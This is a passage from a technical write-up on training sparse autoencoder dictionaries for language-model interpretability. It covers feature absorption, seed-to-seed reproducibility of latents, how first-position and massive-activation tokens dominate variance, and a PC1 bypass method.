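Features also blend when they tend to occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a dictionary with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The second feature appeared only alongside the first, on 20% of the first one's occurrences. The latent learned mostly the first feature, with about a quarter as much of the second mixed in. By the same calculation, if a harm signal appeared on 2% of template tokens, a latent that detects those tokens would have about one fiftieth as much of the harm signal mixed in. A researcher who inspected that latent would see a detector of template tokens and have little reason to suspect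 anything else. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found traces of such mixing at every size they tried, from 128 to 65,536 latents, with most of it in the small ones.

The last possibility is that a concept is **spread across many latents**. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which needs no latent of its own if the dictionary has one for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. The reconstruction still contains the information, but someone who tests latents one at a time won't find it.

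A large dictionary can also split a general feature into fragments. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the pressure to use few latents per token can break "punctuation" into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Training only on the five template positions could therefore split harm too finely. With the harm signal on 1 token in 50, latents for "harmful request about weapons" and "harmful request about fraud" might each reduce the training loss enough to be learned, and a general latent for harm might never form.

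### Features that always occur together

Frequency isn't the whole story, because a feature can be very common and still be impossible to separate from another. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for two features that always appear together with equal strength $s$. Every activation that contains them contains

$$s\,u + s\,v = \sqrt{2}\, s \cdot \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Suppose two features with orthogonal unit directions $u$ and $v$ always appear together in the training tokens, each with strength $s$. A dictionary with one latent for $u$ and another for $v$ reconstructs their sum perfectly, as does a dictionary with a single latent along $u+v$, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. The merged version is sparser, with one active latent instead of two and an L1 penalty of $1.41s$ instead of $2s$, so training for sparsity favors it. If the strengths vary independently,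 a single latent no longer suffices, but many pairs of directions in the same plane may still fit the data equally well.

The choice of tokens can create or break such a tie. Suppose one feature means "the topic is a dangerous chemical" and another means "the user wants instructions". An experimenter collects chats in which users ask how to make dangerous chemicals and keeps only the assistant header, which comes after the whole request. Both features are then on in every training example. If the experimenter also keeps the words of the user's message, the topic feature can appear on its own, on words that come before the request is clear. Adding chats about how to bake bread gives examples where the instructions feature is on without the topic feature. A dictionary trained on text with few refusals may have a similar problem with refusal. Averaging activations over a whole passage can also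 create new ties, because it combines features from different words into one vector.

Having both counterexamples in the data matters. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes toy dictionaries trained on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the dictionary learned a latent for the pair, and the latent for the more general feature did not activate when the specific one was present. In the chemical example, keeping the user's words without adding the harmless chats could produce a "dangerous chemical" latent that doesn't activate when someone asks for instructions.

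The counterexamples must also be frequent enough to matter. On a token with $u$ alone, the merged latent can recover only half of the squared strength, so a separate latent for $u$ saves at most $s^2/2$ there. If such tokens make up a fraction $q$ of the training set, the average saving is at most $q s^2/2$, which must again exceed $\tau$. Even frequent counterexamples won't help if the dictionary can use too few latents at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves, for a case with two features and one permitted active latent, that squared error alone favors mixing features that sometimes occur together.

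Mathematicians have studied when data determine a unique dictionary. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether dictionaries find consistent features, summarizes two requirements. The feature strengths must vary enough to cover the possible combinations, and the directions must satisfy structural conditions. A selection of tokens in which two features always occur together violates the first requirement, however many tokens it contains. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs a case in which one dictionary fits the data well but allows two different sets of active latents for the same activations. When several solutions fit about equally well, the random initialization can determine which one training finds.

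## How can an effect of token choice be told apart from chance?

Two dictionaries trained on different tokens would usually differ even if the tokens had no effect, because their starting weights are random. To attribute a difference to the tokens, a researcher has to know how much two trained dictionaries differ when only their starting weights were different.

### Matching latents

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers usually pair them by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a latent shared if the cosine with its partner reaches a threshold, often 0.7. The sharing rate is the percentage of latents that are shared.

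Here are made-up cosines between two dictionaries, A and B, with four latents each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Pairing each latent in A with the closest one in B gives cosines of 0.95, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.55, so three of the four pass a threshold of 0.7. But A1 and A2 share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent once and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine, which matches A2 with B3 at a cosine of 0.10.

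| Threshold | Sharing rate, best match | Sharing rate, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 25% |

Best-match rates also depend on which dictionary the comparison starts from. If we start from B and find each latent's closest partner, only half of the latents have a partner with a cosine above 0.7. *Position* avoids this threshold by averaging the cosines of the one-to-one pairs. That average is 0.58 here, while *Position* reports about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries trained on language model activations.

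The two matching rules mostly agree on real dictionaries of equal size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most latents get the same partner under both rules. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that the sets of latents matched under each rule overlapped by about 98%.

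Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.7 is far too high to arise between them by chance. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two "shared" latents may still behave differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of a vision model, therefore suggests also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output. Latents can also be matched by when they activate. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), also on a vision model, this ranked training methods in the same order as matching by direction.

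### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this strict test, only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the rate was 30%.

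They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So if someone masks BOS, retrains once and finds that an interpretable latent is missing, the mask may not be the cause.

The seed matters more in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents per token, and less after longer training or with an L1 penalty. Delisle and Tan trace the poor reproducibility of the most influential latents to massive activations.

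Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a new run would contain a match. This probability averaged about 75%, but about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and about 10% in at most 5%. The share of these unstable latents fell with more training and levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents also activated less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

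The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a subspace with fewer effective dimensions, and the subspace from one run also described the unstable latents of other runs accurately, so these latents weren't just noise. Two dictionaries can share a subspace even when their individual latents differ. Suppose one dictionary has two perpendicular latents in a plane, and another has the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Every latent's best match then has a cosine of 0.71, so all of them count as shared at a threshold of 0.7 and none do at 0.75, although both pairs can represent the same plane.

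A change of tokens can easily remove rare features, but these also tend to vary most between seeds, so the loss of one may be due to the seed rather than the tokens. A latent that seems to have disappeared may also still be represented as a mixture of others. Comparing the subspaces spanned by small groups of latents can help to detect this. The groups have to be small because the directions in a large dictionary usually span the whole activation space, so any latent would lie in their span.

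### More data, better scores and reproducible latents

A training mask changes the amount of data as well as its kind. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of amount by training dictionaries on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations, with the smaller sets sampled at random from the same stream. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. The first three scores are for dictionaries with 16,384 latents and a target of 80 active per token.

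| Activations | Loss recovered | Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept | Score of automatic explanations | Latents shared with the 500M dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 97.9% | 73.2% | 0.815 | 2.2% |
| 25M | 98.5% | 78.7% | 0.833 | 16.9% |
| 50M | 98.5% | 72.9% | 0.835 | 28.9% |
| 500M | 98.7% | 76.5% | 0.821 | |

Loss recovered, the version of splice loss measured against zeroed activations, hardly changes after 25 million activations. The next two scores vary without a clear trend. But the sharing rate rises thirteenfold between 5 and 50 million activations. With the older ReLU design it rises from 28% to 47%. Two dictionaries can evidently reconstruct activations about equally well with largely different latents, so similar scores don't show that the features stayed the same when the tokens changed.

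The sharing rate depends heavily on the threshold. For BatchTopK dictionaries trained on 50 million activations from Qwen3 8B, it falls from 73% at a threshold of 0.3 to 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

It's hard to judge how far 28.9% is from the best achievable rate, because the comparison uses only one 500M run. A second 500M run with a new seed might match the first only slightly more often. The runs compared may even have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching latents have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

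Dictionaries trained from the same initialization can look more reproducible than they are. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the reported stability of one earlier method to a shared initialization, and Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries used the same seed. The data-budget paper reports that the number of training steps was fixed and that each activation was used once. Both can't be true if the batch size was constant, because larger budgets would then require more steps. Some of the rise in sharing may therefore come from longer training.

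### Text, seed, architecture, sparsity and width compared

In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), Seonglae Cho compared several causes of difference between dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The figures below are for dictionaries trained on OpenWebText, except in the comparisons between texts.

| What differed | Sharing rate (best match) |
|---|---|
| Text: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
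| Text: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Sparsity: 16, 32 or 64 active latents | 43–56% |
| Architecture: TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU | 54–60% |
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | 55% |
| Seed, with 3,072 latents | 83% |
| Width: latents of a 3,072 dictionary found in a 12,288 one | 89% |
| Width: latents of a 12,288 dictionary found in a 3,072 one | 26% |

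The choice of training text had the largest effect. The low rates for TinyStories are unsurprising because it is a synthetic collection, but even The Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections, gave a rate about half that for a change of seed. Cho's list of trained dictionaries shows the same seed for both, so different starting weights can't explain the gap. A change of architecture made no more difference than a change of seed.

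In the comparison between the two widths, best-match counting must have counted some partners more than once. A rate of 25.56% in the dictionary of 12,288 latents means about 3,140 matched latents, but the smaller dictionary has only 3,072 to match them with. One-to-one matching could not have given a rate above 25%.

Cho acknowledges that best matching may overestimate similarity and that using one small model limits how far the findings generalize. Each setting had at most two seeds, so the table doesn't show how much each rate would vary if the experiment were repeated. The datasets also differ in many ways, including vocabulary, topic and style. The result is good evidence that the choice of documents can matter more than the seed, but the experiment doesn't test whether dropping certain positions from the same documents would also matter more than the seed.

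### What a fair ablation needs

Suppose a researcher trains several dictionaries on each of two token selections, A and B, all with the same number of latents $n$ and each with its own seed. Let $r_{AA}$ be the average sharing rate between two dictionaries trained on A, $r_{BB}$ the same for B, and $r_{AB}$ the average rate between one of each. The effect of token choice is then the gap

$$G = \frac{r_{AA} + r_{BB}}{2} - r_{AB} .$$

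A simple model shows what the gap measures. Imagine a long list of possible latents, where latent $i$ turns up in a run with probability $a_i$ under selection A and $b_i$ under B. Two independent runs on A share it with probability $a_i^2$, two on B with probability $b_i^2$, and one of each with probability $a_i b_i$. Adding these up and dividing by $n$ gives

$$G = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2 ,$$

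which is zero exactly when every latent is equally likely under both selections.

Both baselines are necessary because reproducibility depends on the text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries for Pythia 2.8B trained from different seeds shared 29% of their latents when they used text that the model had generated, and 13% when they used FLAN, an instruction dataset. In the simple model, dictionaries from these two sources could share at most $\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.13} \approx 19\%$ on average, even if both sources favored the same latents in the same proportions. Comparing that 19% with only the 29% baseline would overstate how much the features had changed.

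Two seeds per selection aren't enough to rule out chance. One way to test the gap is to pool all the dictionaries, split them into two equal groups in every possible way, and compute $G$ for each split. If token choice has no effect, the true split is no more likely than any other to give the largest gap. Two seeds per selection allow only three splits, so the true one would give the largest gap by chance a third of the time. Three seeds allow 10 splits and four allow 35, so four per selection is the smallest number that can reach the usual 5% significance level with this test.

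Claims about single latents need even more care. A latent that reappears in half of all runs will be missing from every one of four new runs about 6% of the time. Among 1,000 such latents, about 60 would be missing even if the mask had no effect.

A mask that drops half the positions also halves the training set, and training set size can affect the results. In the Gemma experiment above, going from 25 to 50 million activations raised the sharing rate by 12 percentage points. A good control therefore drops the same number of positions at random from the same documents. The two runs then use the same number of documents, activations and training steps, and differ only in which tokens remain.

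**Matched L0.** Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations that were as far apart as possible, which favored those with large norms. At 50 million activations, this gave better explanations than random sampling (0.853 against 0.835) and slightly lower loss recovered (97.9% against 98.5%). But L0 fell from 80 to 58, although the target was the same. Among the dictionaries trained on random samples, the one with an L0 of 80 also had better explanations and lower loss recovered than the one with an L0 of 160. The lower L0 might therefore account for some or all of the difference. A training mask could also shift L0, so researchers should measure L0 on a common test set and adjust the training until the dictionaries match.

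Both dictionaries also need to be scored on the same test tokens, with a separate score for each class of token, including any class that one of them never saw in training. In the following made-up case, 95% of the test tokens are ordinary words and 5% are template tokens. As before, a loss of 1 means no reconstruction.

| Training tokens | Loss on ordinary words | Loss on template tokens | Loss on all tokens |
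|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.110 |
| All except template tokens | 0.105 | 0.80 | 0.140 |

The dictionary trained without template tokens is worse on both classes of token. But it appears better, scoring 0.105 against 0.110, if each dictionary is tested only on the kinds of token it was trained on, because its test then excludes the hardest 5% of tokens.

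## What happens when first, special and very large-norm tokens are excluded?

The best-studied exclusion removes a small group of tokens whose activations have norms many times larger than the rest. In the middle of GPT-2, these make up about 1.4% of activations, and nearly all of them are at the first position of a sequence. Delisle and Tan (November 2026) measured how training on such activations affects a dictionary, and what happens when they are excluded.

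### How a token gets a massive activation

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Massive activations usually come from one or two of these networks early in the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. If $h$ is the normalized input to such a network at one position, the output in an affected dimension $k$ is roughly

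$$\lambda_k\, (s \cdot h)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large and the direction $s$ is nearly the same for all affected dimensions. A token whose input points along $s$ gets enormous values in those few dimensions at once. For most tokens $s \cdot h$ is close to zero, and nothing unusual happens. Since layers only add to the residual stream, the enormous values stay there until a late layer adds opposite values and cancels them.

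The first token nearly always meets the condition. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed linear map to it whatever text follows. In trained models, this map turns its vector toward $s$. Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary item as the first token in seven models, and in each model more than 98% of the items developed massive activations. Periods and line breaks can also develop massive activations. In the early layers, many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, much as the first token attends only to itself.

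Massive activations then help to create attention sinks. The model normalizes each vector before attention, so a vector with a few very large entries comes out almost the same whichever token it belongs to. Heads can therefore learn to attend to that vector by default. The value they receive from it also hardly varies, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) collects evidence that sinks work like a constant that the model adds to each head's output.

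Massive activations can also shrink while attention sinks remain. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and found that one extra normalization step at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Their measure of sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%, and the model predicted text slightly better. So the size of massive activations depends on design choices that differ between model families.

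Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. The formula above assumes that one step inside the feed-forward network leaves its input nearly unchanged, which was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They trace the trigger to a single input dimension. In Llama 3.2 1B it is dimension 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one example, while every other dimension was below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the network random numbers, massive activations appeared if they moved the largest number to dimension 894, but not if they moved it to either of two other dimensions. On either account, the trigger depends on the vector and not on the token's name, so a list of token types can miss some of the tokens affected.

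### How a few tokens dominate the variance

Once formed, massive activations keep a stable direction, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports. A small group of activations therefore lies far from all the others, and always on the same side. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of activations is displaced by a distance $M$ in one direction, and that the ordinary variation between tokens has a total variance of 1. The displacement adds a variance of

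$$q(1-q)M^2$$

along that direction. With $q = 0.01$ and $M = 100$ this is 99, so a single direction holds about 99% of all the variance. Statisticians call the direction of greatest variance the first principal component, or PC1. A dictionary trained on squared error has far more to gain from reconstructing PC1 than from anything else.

Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia-160M, its share was 10% after the first layer, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. It stayed near that level through the middle of the model, then fell to 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, it never exceeded about 5%.

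In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first position were more than ten times as long as those elsewhere. After they scaled every activation to length 1, first-position activations were by far the easiest to reconstruct. Yet replacing them with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than the same replacement at other positions. Gao and colleagues took this as a sign that the large values are mainly used by attention at later tokens. Their dictionaries also kept producing a latent for the first position, usually paired with another latent that pointed in nearly the opposite direction. They suspected that the opposite latent cancelled unwanted activity in its partner and that the pair was a symptom of failed optimization.

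### Leaving large-norm tokens in

Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents per token, usually five per model, each with a different seed. They ranked the latents by setting each one to zero and recording how much the model's loss rose. Then they checked how many of the top 50 had a match in a dictionary from another seed.

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, whereas about 27 would be expected among 50 latents picked at random. Qwen 2.5 7B and three of the four Pythia models gave similar results, but in the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is weakest, about 90% of the top 50 had a match. Anyone who picks latents by their effect on the model, as researchers often do when they trace a computation, could therefore be studying latents that exist in only one training run.

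The reason is that a dictionary can reconstruct a single direction in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, and take an activation $a v$ with $a > 0$. A dictionary could use one latent along $v$. It could also use two latents,

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u ,$$

each with strength $a / (2\cos\theta)$. The parts along $u$ cancel, and the sum is exactly $a v$. This works for every angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees and every choice of $u$. TopK limits the number of active latents and ignores their strengths, so as long as both latents fit within the limit, the training loss gives no reason to prefer one solution over another.

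The same example explains why these latents seem so important. At an angle of 80 degrees, removing one of the pair leaves a squared error of about $8.3\,a^2$, because the other latent's part along $u$ is no longer cancelled. Removing both leaves only $a^2$. Real dictionaries behave similarly. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1, they got 97.5% of the full effect in GPT-2, although the reconstruction of PC1 was unchanged.

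On large-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents are at least slightly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of 0.01 or more). That leaves almost no active latents for whatever else those tokens represent. On ordinary tokens, the number is about 3 in GPT-2, 1 in Pythia and 27 in Qwen. A wider dictionary doesn't help, since GPT-2 dictionaries with twice as many latents still had 64 that were aligned with PC1 to this degree, compared with 65 before.

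An L1 penalty does help, because it increases with the latents' total strength. In the example above, the two latents have a total strength of $a/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when both point along $v$. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. Older ReLU dictionaries, trained with an L1 penalty, had sharing rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested. The newer designs were therefore more exposed to massive activations. But the penalty needs tuning. In a second GPT-2 experiment, which also limited the size of training updates, the same nominal penalty left only 53 latents alive.

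Large-norm tokens also distort the usual score. Let $w$ be the share of variance along PC1. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}} .$$

The dictionaries reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so only the last term matters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, $1-w$ is 0.00112 and the FVU outside PC1 is 0.33, which gives a total FVU of 0.00037. The dictionary therefore explains 99.96% of the total variance even though it leaves a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

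### Dropping tokens by position or type

If a few tokens cause these effects, excluding them should help. Delisle and Tan tested how much it helps by recomputing PC1 on the remaining tokens. The table gives PC1's share of the variance for sequences of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
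| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position of each sequence solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with BOS, but does almost nothing in Pythia and Qwen, because many of their large-norm tokens come later. About 1.3% of the tokens in this test are first tokens. In a separate sample, large-norm tokens made up 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. If the two samples are comparable, roughly a third of Qwen's large-norm tokens and more than half of Pythia-1.4B's come after the first position.

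Removing most of the large-norm tokens isn't enough either. In Qwen, PC1 has nearly 800 times as much variance as all other directions combined. With two thirds of the large-norm tokens removed, it should still have about 250 times as much, or 99.6% of the total variance, which is close to what Delisle and Tan measured.

Another of their experiments separates Llama from Qwen. When they edited the models' activations to make the amount of PC1 the same at every token, Llama's loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44, so both models depend heavily on this direction. Giving each token the average amount for its position in the sequence brought Llama's loss back to 2.60, but Qwen's only to 4.44. Position alone therefore determines nearly everything that matters about PC1 in Llama, while in Qwen the text matters too, so no rule based only on position can capture it.

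Peng and colleagues found that when BOS is missing from Llama's input, a new sink forms at whichever token comes first. The 91% in the table means that there must also be other large-norm tokens later in the input. These are probably periods and line breaks, which may attend to themselves in the early layers when there is no BOS to attend to, and so acquire massive activations. Masking BOS, which keeps it in the input but drops its activation, reduces PC1 to 3% of the variance in Llama, while removing BOS from the input and dropping nothing raises PC1 to 98%.

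In Gemma 2 2B, removing BOS from the input leaves no dominant direction. This may be partly because Gemma 2 models normalize the output of each block as well as its input. The variant whose massive activations were small in Sun and colleagues' experiment used similar normalization.

Padding may explain why the other Gemma row seems to show that special tokens matter beyond the first position. The "first position" in this test is the first slot of the array that holds the text, so if the software puts padding in front of a short text, BOS comes later and the rule misses it. The token counts support this explanation. Turning BOS off removed only 78 tokens from 128 sequences, presumably because the other 50 sequences were long enough to fill all 128 slots without it. Only those 50 would have had BOS in the first slot. Dropping 50 of 128 BOS activations should lower PC1's share from 76.5% to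 about 67%, which is almost exactly the measured value. A rule based on token type excludes BOS regardless of where the padding is.

Excluding tokens by type can still leave one direction with much of the variance. Delisle and Tan scored the released Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B without start, end and padding tokens. The FVU outside PC1 was still typically about 2.1 times the total FVU, which implies that PC1 held about half of the variance on the remaining tokens. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05. It is safest to compute PC1's share of the variance on the remaining tokens, which takes a few thousand activations and no dictionary.

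Most of these tests measure variance without training new dictionaries. In one GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, however, Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries only on positions after the first, and the sharing rate of the top 50 latents rose from 5.5% to 40%. When they instead kept the ordinary dictionaries and ignored the first position only when ranking latents, the rate rose from 5.5% to 70%. Much of the low sharing rate in GPT-2 therefore comes from which latents the ranking selects.

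### Filtering by norm and its price

Delisle and Tan also tested a norm filter, which removed every training activation whose distance from the mean activation was more than ten times the median distance. They compared the resulting dictionaries with dictionaries trained without the filter, averaging over three seeds. Here "ordinary tokens" are those below the cutoff, and the loss is the model's prediction error when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations at every token.

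| Model | FVU outside PC1, ordinary tokens: unfiltered training | Filtered training | Loss, all tokens: unfiltered training | Filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.136 | 0.134 | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.229 | 0.228 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.278 | 0.343 | 2.50 | 2.87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.198 | 0.195 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

In three models, filtering out these tokens made almost no difference to how well the dictionaries reconstructed ordinary tokens. Evidently the large-norm tokens had not made reconstruction of the others much worse, even though they dominated the loss. But we can't tell from reconstruction scores whether filtering changed the features.

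Qwen got worse by 23% after filtering, which may be related to the mean activation. Large-norm tokens pull the mean of all activations away from the ordinary ones. About 95% of the squared length of ordinary Qwen activations, measured from that mean, still lies along PC1 (calculated from the total and partial scores). A dictionary trained after filtering may therefore still have had to reconstruct a large constant offset. This could explain why filtering didn't help, but not why it made Qwen worse.

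Dictionaries trained with the filter fail badly on the tokens it removed. GPT-2's loss is 1.21 higher than with an unfiltered dictionary, so on average the model gives the correct next token less than a third of the probability. The removed tokens are few, but they are typically attention sinks, so errors in reconstructing them make later predictions worse. For GPT-2, the FVU outside PC1 over all tokens is 77, far worse than guessing the mean.

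This drawback matters little to someone who only wants to know which latents are active on ordinary words, but someone who splices reconstructions into the model would need to keep the original activations at the filtered positions.

The released dictionaries of *Qwen-Scope* behave in the same way. Delisle and Tan scored some of them on Qwen3 8B, with and without activations longer than ten times the median. These are the results for dictionaries with 50 active latents:

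| Layer | Tokens scored | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | 1.02 | 178 |
| 7 | Without the longest 0.8% | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| 18 | All | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| 18 | Without the longest 0.8% | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| 30 | All | 0.074 | 0.295 |
| 30 | Without the longest 0.8% | 0.283 | 0.308 |

At layer 18, the dictionary reconstructs the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms so poorly that including them makes the error outside PC1 about sixty times as large. Total FVU is still lower (better) on all tokens than on ordinary ones, so it is misleading on its own.

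Layer 30 also gives a clue to the cutoff, which the Qwen team did not report. The error outside PC1 at that layer is about the same with and without the longest activations, so the dictionary reconstructs them reasonably well and probably saw them in training. Nearly all of them are between 10 and 20 times the median length, while the longest activations at layers 7 and 18 are more than 20 times the median. If the team used the same multiple of the median for every layer, it was probably above 10. That rule would have excluded these tokens from dictionary training at early and middle layers but included them at late ones.

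### Removing the direction and keeping the tokens

Delisle and Tan propose removing PC1 from every activation instead of removing tokens. With $\mu$ as the mean activation and $v$ as the PC1 direction, the dictionary gets

$$x' = (x - \mu) - v\,\big(v \cdot (x-\mu)\big)$$

as its input and learns to reconstruct it. To turn the output $\hat{x}'$ back into an activation for the model, one adds the missing part:

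$$\hat{x} = \mu + \hat{x}' + v\,\big(v \cdot (x-\mu)\big) .$$

Delisle and Tan call the method a bypass. It returns the large values unchanged, so the attention sinks keep working. The dictionary still trains on every token, including the first.

In the models where important latents had been hard to reproduce, the sharing rate of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside PC1 improved in all nine models tested, by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 1% to 5% in the others. Splice loss fell by 44% in Qwen, by 8% in GPT-2 and by 3% in Gemma 2 9B. Part of the gain comes from the bypass storing an extra number for each token, the amount of PC1. When Delisle and Tan compensated by allowing one fewer latent, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in reconstruction, and GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B kept between 68% and 80%.

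Two other kinds of preprocessing, both tested in Qwen, also keep all the tokens. Centring each activation and scaling it to length 1, as Gao and colleagues did, raised the error outside PC1 from 0.32 to 0.47. Whitening, which rescales the directions to make their variances more nearly equal, reduced this error slightly more than the bypass did, but the total error was 2.4 times that of an ordinary dictionary.

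The bypass leaves PC1 unexplained because no latent has to represent it. For at least some purposes, this omits little useful information. Simple classifiers trained on GPT-2's activations averaged 80.0% accuracy across four text classification tasks with or without PC1, and 38% with PC1 alone. These results don't show whether PC1 carries rarer kinds of information at particular tokens.

With the bypass, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a match in another run, about as many as without it in most models. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, the sharing rate of the top 50 latents was already 96% without the bypass and fell to 92% with it.

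Tests of the latents' usefulness gave uneven results. Delisle and Tan had one language model write explanations of the top latents and another use them to predict where each latent would be active. The predictions improved in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but got worse in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They also tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five latents. In Pythia-1.4B, editing latents from the ordinary top 50 never worked, while editing latents from the bypass dictionary worked 37.5% of the time. In Qwen, the success rate was only 2%.

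A simpler fix works nearly as well for an existing dictionary. Delisle and Tan left the dictionary unchanged and removed every latent that leans toward PC1 from the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of the live latents, and the sharing rate of the new top 50 was between 77.5% and 96%. These latents switched the verb in 32% of the Pythia cases and 4% of the Qwen cases. The fix lets someone studying important latents in a published dictionary avoid most of the unstable ones without training anything, but it doesn't improve the reconstruction.

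### Register tokens in vision models

Image models develop similar outliers, usually on background patches. Some designs add register tokens, extra positions that correspond to no part of the image, to give the model somewhere else to store intermediate results. In DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 96% of the variance across image patches, compared with 4% in a version trained with registers. The total FVU of dictionaries trained on the patches rose from 0.013 to 0.43 with registers, while the FVU outside PC1 rose only from 0.34 to 0.44, so most of the apparent decline in reconstruction came from losing a direction that had been easy to reconstruct. Registers did not make the latents more reproducible. Their sharing rate fell from 29% to 16%, and applying the bypass to the original model lowered it to 17%.

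## How much does the kind of text matter?

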